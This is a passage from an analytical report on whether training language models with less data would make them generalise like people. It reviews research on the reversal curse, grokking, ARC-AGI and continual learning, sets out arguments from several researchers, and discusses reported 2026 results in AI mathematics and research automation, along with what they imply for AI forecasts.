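
The index doesn't measure generalisation to unfamiliar tasks either. Many benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and science, which labs train their models on heavily. A score may rise because the model has become more general, or because it has practised more problems like those in the tests. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that loss is an incomplete guide to ability, but they don't show whether data-efficient training would help with tasks unlike any in the training data.

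### Knowledge in the parameters and knowledge in the prompt

In one well-studied failure of generalisation, models can't reliably use facts in a different form from the one they were trained on. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had the same trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

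Models rarely have this problem when the statement is in the prompt, because they can look back at the whole sentence and use whichever part the question requires. Training instead adjusts the parameters to make the next token more probable. A sentence that begins with Hawthorne's name therefore strengthens the association from the name to the music, but doesn't require the model to produce the name when given the music.

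Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning more carefully in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They wrote collections of facts with nonsense words, so that the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. They trained one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash further on the facts and gave another the whole collection in its prompt. The tests included reversed facts and simple deductions, such as concluding that all troffs are yomps because all troffs are glons and all glons are yomps. The model with the facts in its prompt generally did better, although training sometimes worked well when the facts belonged to a larger, familiar structure.

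The team then put the facts in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and deductions, and added these to the original training text. This improved the trained model's performance on several kinds of test. The extra text narrows the gap because it states conclusions that the model would otherwise have to draw for itself. The model does the reasoning once, before training, and training then stores the result in its parameters.

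Another experiment suggests that training on synthetic text about a source can provide much of the benefit of having the source at hand. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues started with about 1.3 million tokens of books and articles and had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about connections between the people, places and ideas in them. A smaller model trained on this text could answer questions about the sources without looking at them, and its accuracy improved by about 80% as much as it would have with access to the relevant documents. As with other synthetic data, some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model that wrote the text.

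There are too many possible conclusions to write them all out. Just 1,000 facts can be paired in 499,500 ways, and larger combinations add many more. Most pairs lead to nothing useful, so a person or program has to choose which to explore. If a later question depends on a connection that was never explored, augmentation won't have helped the model answer it. Augmentation therefore widens the range of familiar questions more than it improves the model's ability to deal with unfamiliar ones.

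Some changes to the training method have a more general effect. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other selected phrases intact in the reversed text. The models became much better at recalling facts in reverse. They also did better on standard tests than models trained on the same original text in only one direction. This is one of the nearest things to evidence that a single technique can improve both data efficiency and generalisation, but the technique was designed to produce the specific kind of generalisation that improved.

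Chen and colleagues also found that reversed passages helped, but that filling in the middle of a passage did much less to control overfitting. They attribute this to the task being too different from left-to-right prediction, the only skill that the loss measured. Researchers who choose methods by held-out loss alone could therefore reject one that teaches a different useful ability.

Storing the original experience may work better than trying to anticipate every question. *Latent learning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) argues that models often fail to retain information that seems irrelevant during training but becomes useful later. In its experiments, a system that could retrieve the right training examples and put them in its prompt generalised better on many such problems. However, the researchers ensured that the system retrieved relevant examples. A practical system would have to find them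 among trillions of tokens, sometimes with nothing to indicate what it should look for.

### When a network stops memorising and finds a rule

The best evidence that regularisation can produce wide generalisation comes from a phenomenon called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained small networks to complete tables of arithmetic-like operations. One network learned division with remainders from half of the possible problems. It answered nearly all of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the problems it hadn't seen. For most of that time, it appeared to have only memorised its examples.

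Strong weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other methods the team tried. In this experiment, the same change made learning more data-efficient and produced a solution that worked on unseen problems.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer starts again from 0 after 112. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It represented each number as an angle and combined two numbers by using a standard formula from trigonometry:

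cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and w equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network then scored each candidate answer *c* by computing cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. Wrong answers can also score close to 1 for a single value of k, so the network added the scores for several values. It had learned a method of addition that worked just as well for pairs outside its training set.

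Weight decay favours a rule of this kind because it penalises large parameters. A network needs larger parameters to memorise more examples, but a rule needs the same parameters however many examples it covers. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that there is therefore a critical amount of data above which the rule needs smaller parameters than memorising does. They confirmed an unusual prediction of this theory, that a network that had found the rule would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples.

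These experiments have two important limits. The unseen problems came from the same table as the training problems, so the networks generalised only in-distribution. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 can't add modulo 127. Also, one short rule explains the whole table, whereas much of what a language model must learn is arbitrary. For example, regularisation can't enable a network to work out the capital of Burkina Faso from the capitals of other countries.

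### Rules that don't combine

Boshi Wang and colleagues tested a task closer to ordinary reasoning in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They gave networks invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them, like "Who is the wife of the author of this book?" After very long training, the networks could answer new questions if the individual facts had appeared in other two-step questions, but not if the facts had appeared only on their own.

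The team traced the failure to where the networks stored the facts. To answer a two-step question in one pass, a network has to look up the author in its earlier layers and the author's wife in its later ones. The later layers had stored copies of only the facts that earlier questions had required as a second step, so they lacked the fact about a particular author's wife if no earlier question had used it that way. Letting the layers share parameters helped because a fact stored once was then available at both steps.

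Networks did much better at comparing values, such as deciding which of two people was older. They could look up both ages at once in the same layers, and what they learned extended to facts they had never used in a comparison. The same kind of training therefore generalised broadly on one task and narrowly on another, depending on how well the network's structure suited the task. A lab that relied on grokking would need to know how broadly each kind of reasoning would generalise. Writing out intermediate steps avoids the problem with two-step questions, because the model can find the author, write down the name and then look up the author's wife, starting again from the first layer. This may be one reason reasoning models are so much more capable than their loss suggests.

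Networks can also produce identical results in very different ways. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues illustrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) with small networks that each draw a single picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the most interesting pictures and a program made variations on them. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

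The two kinds of network gave the same output, so a test of their accuracy would not have distinguished them. But they behaved differently when the researchers changed individual parameters. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, one parameter opened and closed the mouth while the rest of the face stayed intact. Changing parameters in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured, entangled representation, which stores what should be a single idea in several unconnected pieces and mixes ideas that should be separate.

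If large language models have similar internal structure, a lower loss won't necessarily make them better at recombining what they know. But drawing one picture doesn't require a network to learn what skulls have in common, whereas a language model must predict text about millions of related subjects. That variety might lead it to organise its knowledge better. The experiment shows that networks can perform equally well without understanding equally well, but it leaves open how fractured a large model's knowledge is.

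### Could a large language model make the same jump?

The most ambitious proposal for extending these results is *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern. Gwern observes that language models predict text better than people do but make strange mistakes, while people forget most of what they read but generalise well. The essay suggests that the two are at opposite ends of a trade-off between variance, which is how much a learner's conclusions depend on the particular examples it saw, and bias, which is the error that remains however many examples it sees. On this account, language models keep variance low by training on enormous amounts of text, while brains keep bias low by using far more connections than they need to fit their experience.

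The essay's recipe for a more human-like model has three main parts:

1. Build a network with trillions of parameters, far more than the data seems to justify.
2. Train it on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset.
3. Use very large parameter adjustments in repeated cycles, with strong regularisation, for relatively few steps.

The large adjustments should prevent the network from settling into a solution that memorises the text. They might "catapult" it to parameters that encode more general rules. Such a model would look poor for most of its training and would never remember many facts. If the method worked, the model should also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake. Gwern suggests testing the idea on difficult arithmetic and on classifying small images, but rates it "unlikely" to be right.

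A first test with a large network might not take much compute by a frontier lab's standards. Training 5 trillion parameters once on 10 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the total used to train Grok 4. A hundred passes would take about 6% of that total. So compute alone can't explain the lack of a public demonstration, at least for labs that already have enough memory to train models of that size.

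Kim and colleagues' experiments provide weak evidence against a sudden jump. They used up to seven parameters per token and about 30 times the usual weight decay, and their losses fell smoothly as the models grew. But the example above would have 500 parameters per token, and Kim and colleagues didn't use the large, cyclical adjustments that Gwern considers essential. The q0 method does raise and lower its learning rate in cycles, but it does so to collect varied models for an ensemble, and its gains were mainly in held-out loss. These results don't rule out Gwern's proposal, but they show no sign of the broad generalisation it predicts.

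### Learning a rule from a few examples

The best-known attempt to measure learning from few examples is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, a model can't succeed just by memorising answers from other puzzles.

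GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles. In December 2024, a preview of o3 solved 75.7%, and a version that used 172 times as much computation solved 87.5%. *Thoughts on OpenAI o3* (2024) puts the spending limit for the lower score at $10,000 and estimates that the higher score cost more than $1.5 million. That year, Solim LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people and found an average score of 64% on one public set of puzzles.

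GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, so most of o3's improvement in learning unfamiliar rules must have come from later training and longer reasoning rather than better text prediction. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public puzzles, which helped. *o3 oh my* notes that the model still failed some very easy tasks, and The Decoder reported in 2025 that the released version of o3 was much weaker than the preview.

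Later models solved the puzzles far more cheaply. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at about $12 per puzzle. On a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, people average about 60%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026 at about $14 per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. People could complete all of them, while leading models scored below 1% at launch. Much more capable models have appeared since, so that score is a poor guide to what models can do now.

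High scores on the first two sets show that models can learn some new rules from a few examples, but not that they are as data-efficient as people. This is because labs have given the models a lot of practice on similar puzzles and can let them generate thousands of tokens per attempt, while a person usually sees the rule after a few minutes with no special training.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. The puzzles require some basic knowledge of objects, shapes, counting and symmetry, which people have from a lifetime of seeing and handling things. A language model often receives each grid as rows of digits, so a square that is obvious to a person becomes a pattern spread across several lines of text. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, people did badly at video games that were disguised so that they couldn't use this kind of visual knowledge.

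Keya Hu and colleagues provided some direct support for this objection in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025). They treated each grid as an image and trained a network with only 18 million parameters on ARC puzzles alone. A combination of such models solved 60.4% of the first set, close to the human average. The network's design and training built in useful assumptions, for example that a pattern keeps its meaning when it moves or changes size. With those assumptions, a tiny model did better than many much larger ones, so ARC-AGI partly measures whether the solver already has the right way of looking at a grid.

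## Would learning from less data be enough for human-like generality?

Learning from less data would not be enough by itself. Two learners can need equally few examples and still respond differently to new cases, because the examples don't determine how a rule extends beyond them. A system that could pick up any new task from a few examples, and keep what it learned, would come close to human generality. But a training method can greatly reduce the amount of text needed without producing such a system. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which refuted several sceptical predictions, but models of the same generation still fell short of people at open-ended research.

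### Equal data efficiency, different answers

One simple task is to name the hour that comes three hours after a given hour on a 12-hour clock. The training and test examples all use given hours from 1 to 9, so the answers run from 4 to 12. Two learners both assume that the answer is always the same distance ahead of the given hour. The line learner treats numbers as points on an endless line, while the dial learner treats them as positions on a dial, where 1 follows 12.

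One example, such as 2 → 5, is enough for both the line learner and the dial learner. Each infers that the distance is three and answers every question from 1 to 9 correctly, so both have a held-out loss of zero. A learner that could only memorise would need all nine examples, which gives both learners a data-efficiency multiplier of 9 relative to it. But when the question is 11, the line learner answers 14 and the dial learner answers 2. The dial learner is right if the numbers are hours, while the line learner is right if they are parcel weights in kilograms and packaging adds three.

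More examples from 1 to 9 can't settle the matter. Suppose another learner considers both rules possible. By Bayes' rule, their relative probability after the learner has seen the data is

P(dial | data)/P(line | data) = P(dial)/P(line) × P(data | dial)/P(data | line)

Both rules predict every answer for inputs from 1 to 9 with certainty, so the last fraction is 1. After a thousand such examples, the learner is exactly as unsure as it was at the start. A single example from outside the range, 11 → 2, rules out the line.

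A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. In a neural network, this bias comes from the network's design, its training procedure and what it learned earlier. A language model that has read about clocks will probably give the right answer if the question mentions hours. Weight decay also adds a bias, roughly towards simpler rules. But "add three" is simpler than "add three, then subtract 12 if the result is above 12", so here a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong answer.

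No set of assumptions is right for every task. A training method may be data-efficient on web text because its assumptions suit that text, and have no advantage elsewhere. Strong weight decay, for example, helped the models that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch on web text, but not the model they trained further on mathematics.

### The case for a close link

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, built data efficiency into a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet's full formula uses the lengths of computer programs, but its main idea is roughly

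intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty)/(prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the full solution that is missing from the simplest solution to the training examples. In the clock task, the difficulty is zero if the test covers only 1 to 9, because "add three" works for those hours, so neither learner would get credit for its speed. If the test covers all 12 hours, the dial learner gets some credit, but less than it would if its designer hadn't built in the dial.

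Chollet's definition links efficiency to generality by counting only efficiency at tasks that require generalisation. A method with a large multiplier on held-out text may not have this kind of efficiency, because held-out text closely resembles the training text.

Forethought makes an empirical case for linking weak data efficiency to weak generalisation, and considers them so closely tied that it uses the term "sample efficiency" for both. The case is strongest for a system that can learn on the job. The learner that couldn't choose between the line and the dial might get its first question about 11 wrong, but after one correction it would get everything right. For many employers, a worker who makes a mistake once is nearly as good as one who never makes it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports in the newsletter Interconnects that Chollet made a similar point in a conversation with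 Dwarkesh Patel, where he saw no difference between adapting to a new task and learning on the fly.

Fast learning can therefore replace generalisation when mistakes do little harm and feedback comes quickly, but not in a negotiation that happens only once, or in a research project where it takes five years to find out whether the first decision was right.

### Sutskever and the two students

Ilya Sutskever's main complaint, that models generalise far worse than people, is partly about how much practice models need. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student,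 but more extreme, because labs collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever also doubts that evolution explains the difference. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but their ancestors had no use for algebra or programming. If people learn these subjects quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better general way of learning.

The comparison shows that quick learning and broad ability go together in people, but not that one causes the other. The second student's 100 hours are a sign of an ability the student already had. When Patel asked what this student had been doing beforehand, Sutskever answered that some people have "it". A tutor could greatly shorten the first student's training by picking the 100 most useful hours of exercises, without giving that student "it".

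Sutskever also separates efficiency from generalisation. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well an attempt is going before the final result arrives, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says a lab could get the same results without them, only more slowly. Sutskever considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem, and on this view a large gain in data efficiency could leave it unsolved.

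### Ruthenis and the limits of the training data

In *A Bear Case* (2025), AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis describes language models as competent only at scattered problems, those whose solutions appear in their training data and close variants of them. A model may therefore do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one, even if anybody who could do the first could also do the second. On this view, people overestimate how well models generalise because they don't know what the training data contains. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at fixed tasks with easily checked answers, but wouldn't help much with other tasks.

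If this is right, data-efficient training would make each point cheaper to add without making its neighbourhood any larger.

The weakness of the argument is that many familiar steps can lead to an unfamiliar conclusion. In a proof, for example, every step may resemble something in the training data even though the conclusion is far from anything in it. Suppose a model gets each step right only half the time, but a checker catches every mistake and the model can try each step 20 times. It would have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 steps. Without a checker, a model that was right 99.9% of the time would have only about a 0.005% chance of completing them without a mistake.

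This calculation assumes that the model can identify which steps are worth attempting. A checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it will lead to a useful result. Ruthenis's view is therefore more plausible for work that often requires judging what to try next.

### Bouchard on frozen skills

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that a large collection of skills isn't general intelligence if the system can't adapt them. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated recorded human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even if a professional had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, as Bouchard generously assumes, that would total about 23 years, and the professional would have learned more than 2,500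 times as fast.

AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended. Some leading players suspect that its results levelled off because the few opponents at the top played it repeatedly and found its weaknesses. Bouchard expects AlphaStar to have the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one day, but he expects a person to win a best-of-100 match played over a month. Most jobs are more like the longer match, because clients, rivals and tools keep changing.

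This is an argument against relying on scale, but it supports the link between data efficiency and generality. Bouchard defines general intelligence largely as the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, so a system that could do this in any domain would meet most of the definition. Data-efficient pre-training wouldn't necessarily produce such a system, because a lab could train a model on a tenth of the usual text and then freeze its parameters, as DeepMind froze AlphaStar's.

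However, a language model with fixed parameters can still adapt through in-context learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games. Models can also write notes for later use, but they generally can't absorb months of experience the way an employee does.

### Benson-Tilsen on partial concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, is the sceptic who most directly rejects the idea that data efficiency would lead to generality. Benson-Tilsen argues that more training of the same kind, even if continuous, gives a model more partial concepts. These work in the contexts where they appeared in the training data, but the model can't easily adapt them to a new purpose. People, by contrast, quickly find new analogies, invent concepts and rework old ones.

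Benson-Tilsen calls data efficiency a side issue. If someone built a model as good as GPT-4 using only ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years, Benson-Tilsen would be very surprised and would expect human-level AI somewhat sooner. Much stronger evidence that it was coming sooner would be models creating interesting new concepts, such as reinventing Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, the 19th-century proof that no list can contain every real number.

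Another participant in the discussion replied that models lack new ideas for two simpler reasons: their parameters don't change after training, and they have no long-term memory. A scientist builds a big insight from many small ones, but a model can't do this if it loses the small ones at the end of each session. Benson-Tilsen answered that the participant was assuming memory and feedback would help a model as much as they would help a person. People have other mental machinery for using memory and feedback, which models may lack.

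Researchers could help settle this by training a data-efficient model on text with every trace of the diagonal argument removed, giving it a good memory and plenty of time, and seeing whether it finds the idea. If it succeeded and an ordinary model with the same loss and memory failed, that would be strong evidence for the link.

### Sutton on learning from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field made a mistake when it began treating training as a separate phase. He and Khurram Javed, who together founded the company Oak Lab, discuss the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it must keep updating from its own experience. They consider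 synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton's objection would still apply to a model that learned everything it knew from only as much text as a child encounters. If it then stopped learning, it would gradually become outdated as the world changed. But continual learning also requires data efficiency. A system that updated itself after every conversation but needed thousands of examples to change one behaviour would adapt too slowly to be much use as a colleague.

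One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that this method helps networks remain able to learn over long sequences of tasks. Losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting, so Sutton's claim goes further than their result.

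Other researchers agree that continual learning matters but disagree about what is missing. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Infinite Faculty) that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Lambert thinks models with enough memory and context don't need to change their parameters.

### Do learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks?

Several of these objections concern what a trained network can do, and Forethought replies that we should look instead at the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on one task usually does badly at another, but the same algorithm often works for both. A lab with a very data-efficient algorithm could therefore train a new network, or retrain an old one, on a little data from each new field. As a precedent, Forethought cites human learning, which natural selection shaped for hunting on the savanna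 but which also works for string theory.

Labs could also test for transfer, which evolution couldn't do. Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then trying it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. An algorithm that works on all of these would probably work on many physical tasks too.

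Forethought's two main examples, AlphaZero and the Transformer, support only part of this argument. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, training a separate network for each. But all three are two-player games with no hidden information, and the developers gave AlphaZero the exact rules, so it could easily play millions of practice games. For StarCraft II, which hides much of the map from each player and offers far more possible moves, DeepMind used a different training method that initially relied on human games. AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can transfer between similar problems, but it needed tens of millions of games to do so.

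The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, has transferred much further. Its inventors developed it for translation, and it now also processes images and sound and controls robots. But this generality initially required more data. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that Transformers trained on about 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than conventional image networks of similar size. The Transformers overtook those networks only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

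A design that learns from less data can be less general. Conventional image networks, for example, are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. This helps them learn from fewer images but doesn't help with understanding a contract. The Transformer makes fewer assumptions, so it suits more kinds of data but needs more of each.

The conflict isn't inevitable. Hugo Touvron and colleagues soon trained Transformers to a competitive level on the smaller collection by using stronger regularisation, distillation and altered copies of the images. However, the cropping and flipping they used to make those copies also rely on assumptions about pictures. Forethought is right that learning algorithms can transfer widely, but its examples don't show that their data efficiency transfers too. EfficientZero V2 is better evidence, since it learned both Atari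 games and simulated robot control from little experience.

### Is human-like learning necessary?

Lambert replies to the sceptics that AI doesn't need to learn as people do. Lambert compares AI developers to engineers trying to turn the Wright brothers' aircraft into a Boeing 737 as fast as possible, rather than trying to build a bird. Lambert argues that models already pick up subtle context quickly, and that most do poorly at ordinary office work because they aren't given the context an employee has. By one model's estimate, everything published on Interconnects comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the prompt of an existing model. In 2025, Lambert expected better tools for managing such context in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

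Lambert accepts that this has a limit. Some work, such as new biological research, requires skills that models must learn from scratch because no large collection of examples exists.

When Patel returned to the subject in 2026, Lambert commented that focusing on data efficiency was like spending a career fixing weaknesses instead of using strengths. He added that the human brain proves efficient learning is possible, but that reproducing it might take $100 trillion of research. Patel replied that current models can be very valuable without it, but that comparing them with people shows what developers still have to solve before AI is fully general. They disagree less than it seems, because Lambert is mostly describing what makes AI transformative and Patel is asking what would make it general.

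### Did AI mathematics refute the sceptics?

Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and doubted that training with a million times more data and computing power would change this. A year later, this view was clearly wrong.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just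 solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and conceded that the other predictions might fail if it did. Open problems remain in mathematics, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. These results contradict the claim that models work only in the immediate neighbourhood of their training data, unless "neighbourhood" includes anything that a long chain of valid steps can reach.

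Ruthenis also predicted that reports of discoveries by AI would prove misleading, partly because people would choose promising problems and pick out the good answers. This is partly true of the Riemann proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is less true of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that most came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months.

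Benson-Tilsen's claim about new concepts is harder to judge. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas", but a number theorist Torres cites says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the result to 13 statements that it leaves unproved. Until mathematicians understand the proof, they can't say whether it rests on a new concept or on a remarkable combination of old ones.

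These results don't show that the models learn efficiently, because Claude and OpenAI's models trained on enormous amounts of text and mathematical answers can be checked almost perfectly. The results therefore support Lambert's view that a system doesn't need human-like data efficiency to extend human knowledge. They are also consistent with Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check.

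### Research without an easy check

Epoch AI tested models on work that is hard to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards the group applies to people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six recent models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

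On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference fits Sutskever's account, because a model that can't tell good work from bad has little basis for abandoning its first attempt and no reliable way to learn from practice without an outside judge. But it doesn't prove that the models generalise poorly, since developers may have trained them to finish quickly and the tasks come from a single organisation.

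A related test had a clear score, but the models still did badly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one that they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, even though the models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. So an automatic score isn't always enough. A computer can check a step of a proof almost at once, but each of these experiments takes time and money, so a model can't test thousands of poor guesses. However, most human researchers would probably also fail to match a successful published technique on the same budget.

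These results are consistent with a weaker version of Ruthenis's position. Models are no longer competent only in a few narrow areas, but their abilities are still uneven, and they do best where they can easily check many attempts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reaches a similar view from using the model, calling it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, with gaps that no longer look like simple errors.

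Sutskever's claim that people generalise better also still holds, at least for judging unfamiliar work, as does Bouchard's point about lasting adaptation. Sutton's objection is largely untested, because neither the proofs nor Epoch's tasks required a model to improve at a job over several months. Training on less text addresses none of these weaknesses directly. It would help most if it also let a model learn from a few corrections from a colleague or a failed experiment, and held-out loss doesn't measure that ability.

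## What do the findings imply for forecasts of AI progress?

The findings count against forecasts that a shortage of text will halt AI progress, and against forecasts that data-efficient training will soon let AI do any job. Methods that get more from the same text could postpone the shortage by a few years. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend less on these methods, because AI already seems to be speeding up that research despite needing far more data than people do. How fast AI could take over other work after automating AI research depends much more on whether it can invent a learner that needs little data. Models did badly at that kind of invention in the closest test so far.

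### Past progress came largely from better text

Many forecasts extrapolate from past improvements in training, so it matters where those improvements came from. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) divides the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2025 between model recipes and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model, and include changes to the network's design, training algorithm and settings. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, which is far larger and was selected by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

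They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe on new text. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model could reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the computation. The newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they made training 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Better text accounts for roughly two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

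The experiments used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4's training. At Chinchilla's ratio, 10^19 operations would train a model with 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little room to store junk, and that a large model can learn from almost anything. They also think better recipes have been valuable mainly for making huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Small experiments don't measure that benefit.

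Other studies support this last point. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 results between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Over six years, that rate would give a 512-fold gain, more than ten times Patel and Han's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) combined small-scale tests of individual innovations with published estimates, but could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from improvements that grow with scale, above all the switch from older recurrent networks to the Transformer.

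None of these figures measures data efficiency. Suppose filtering for better text cuts the computation needed to reach some test score 12-fold. If the lab shrinks the model and the training text equally, each becomes about 3.5 times smaller. But if the filter keeps only one page in ten, the lab needs almost three times as much raw text as before. Filtering then saves computation but uses more raw text, whereas the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained save text by using thousands of times more computation. A long record of savings in computation is therefore little evidence that savings in text will follow. Forethought also considers it unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved over time.

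### Money and text could run short together

A 2025 forecast predicts that growth in the computing power used for training will slow sharply after about 2028. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. The computation chips provide per dollar rises only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of that growth came from higher spending. If the trend continued, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which no company could afford unless AI had become far more profitable.

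If spending then stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as chips improved. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years, until 2050. The forecaster later moved that date to about 2045, because the largest companies would probably keep raising their budgets slowly. Text would run short at around the same time. In 2025 it was uncertain whether reinforcement learning could create new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.
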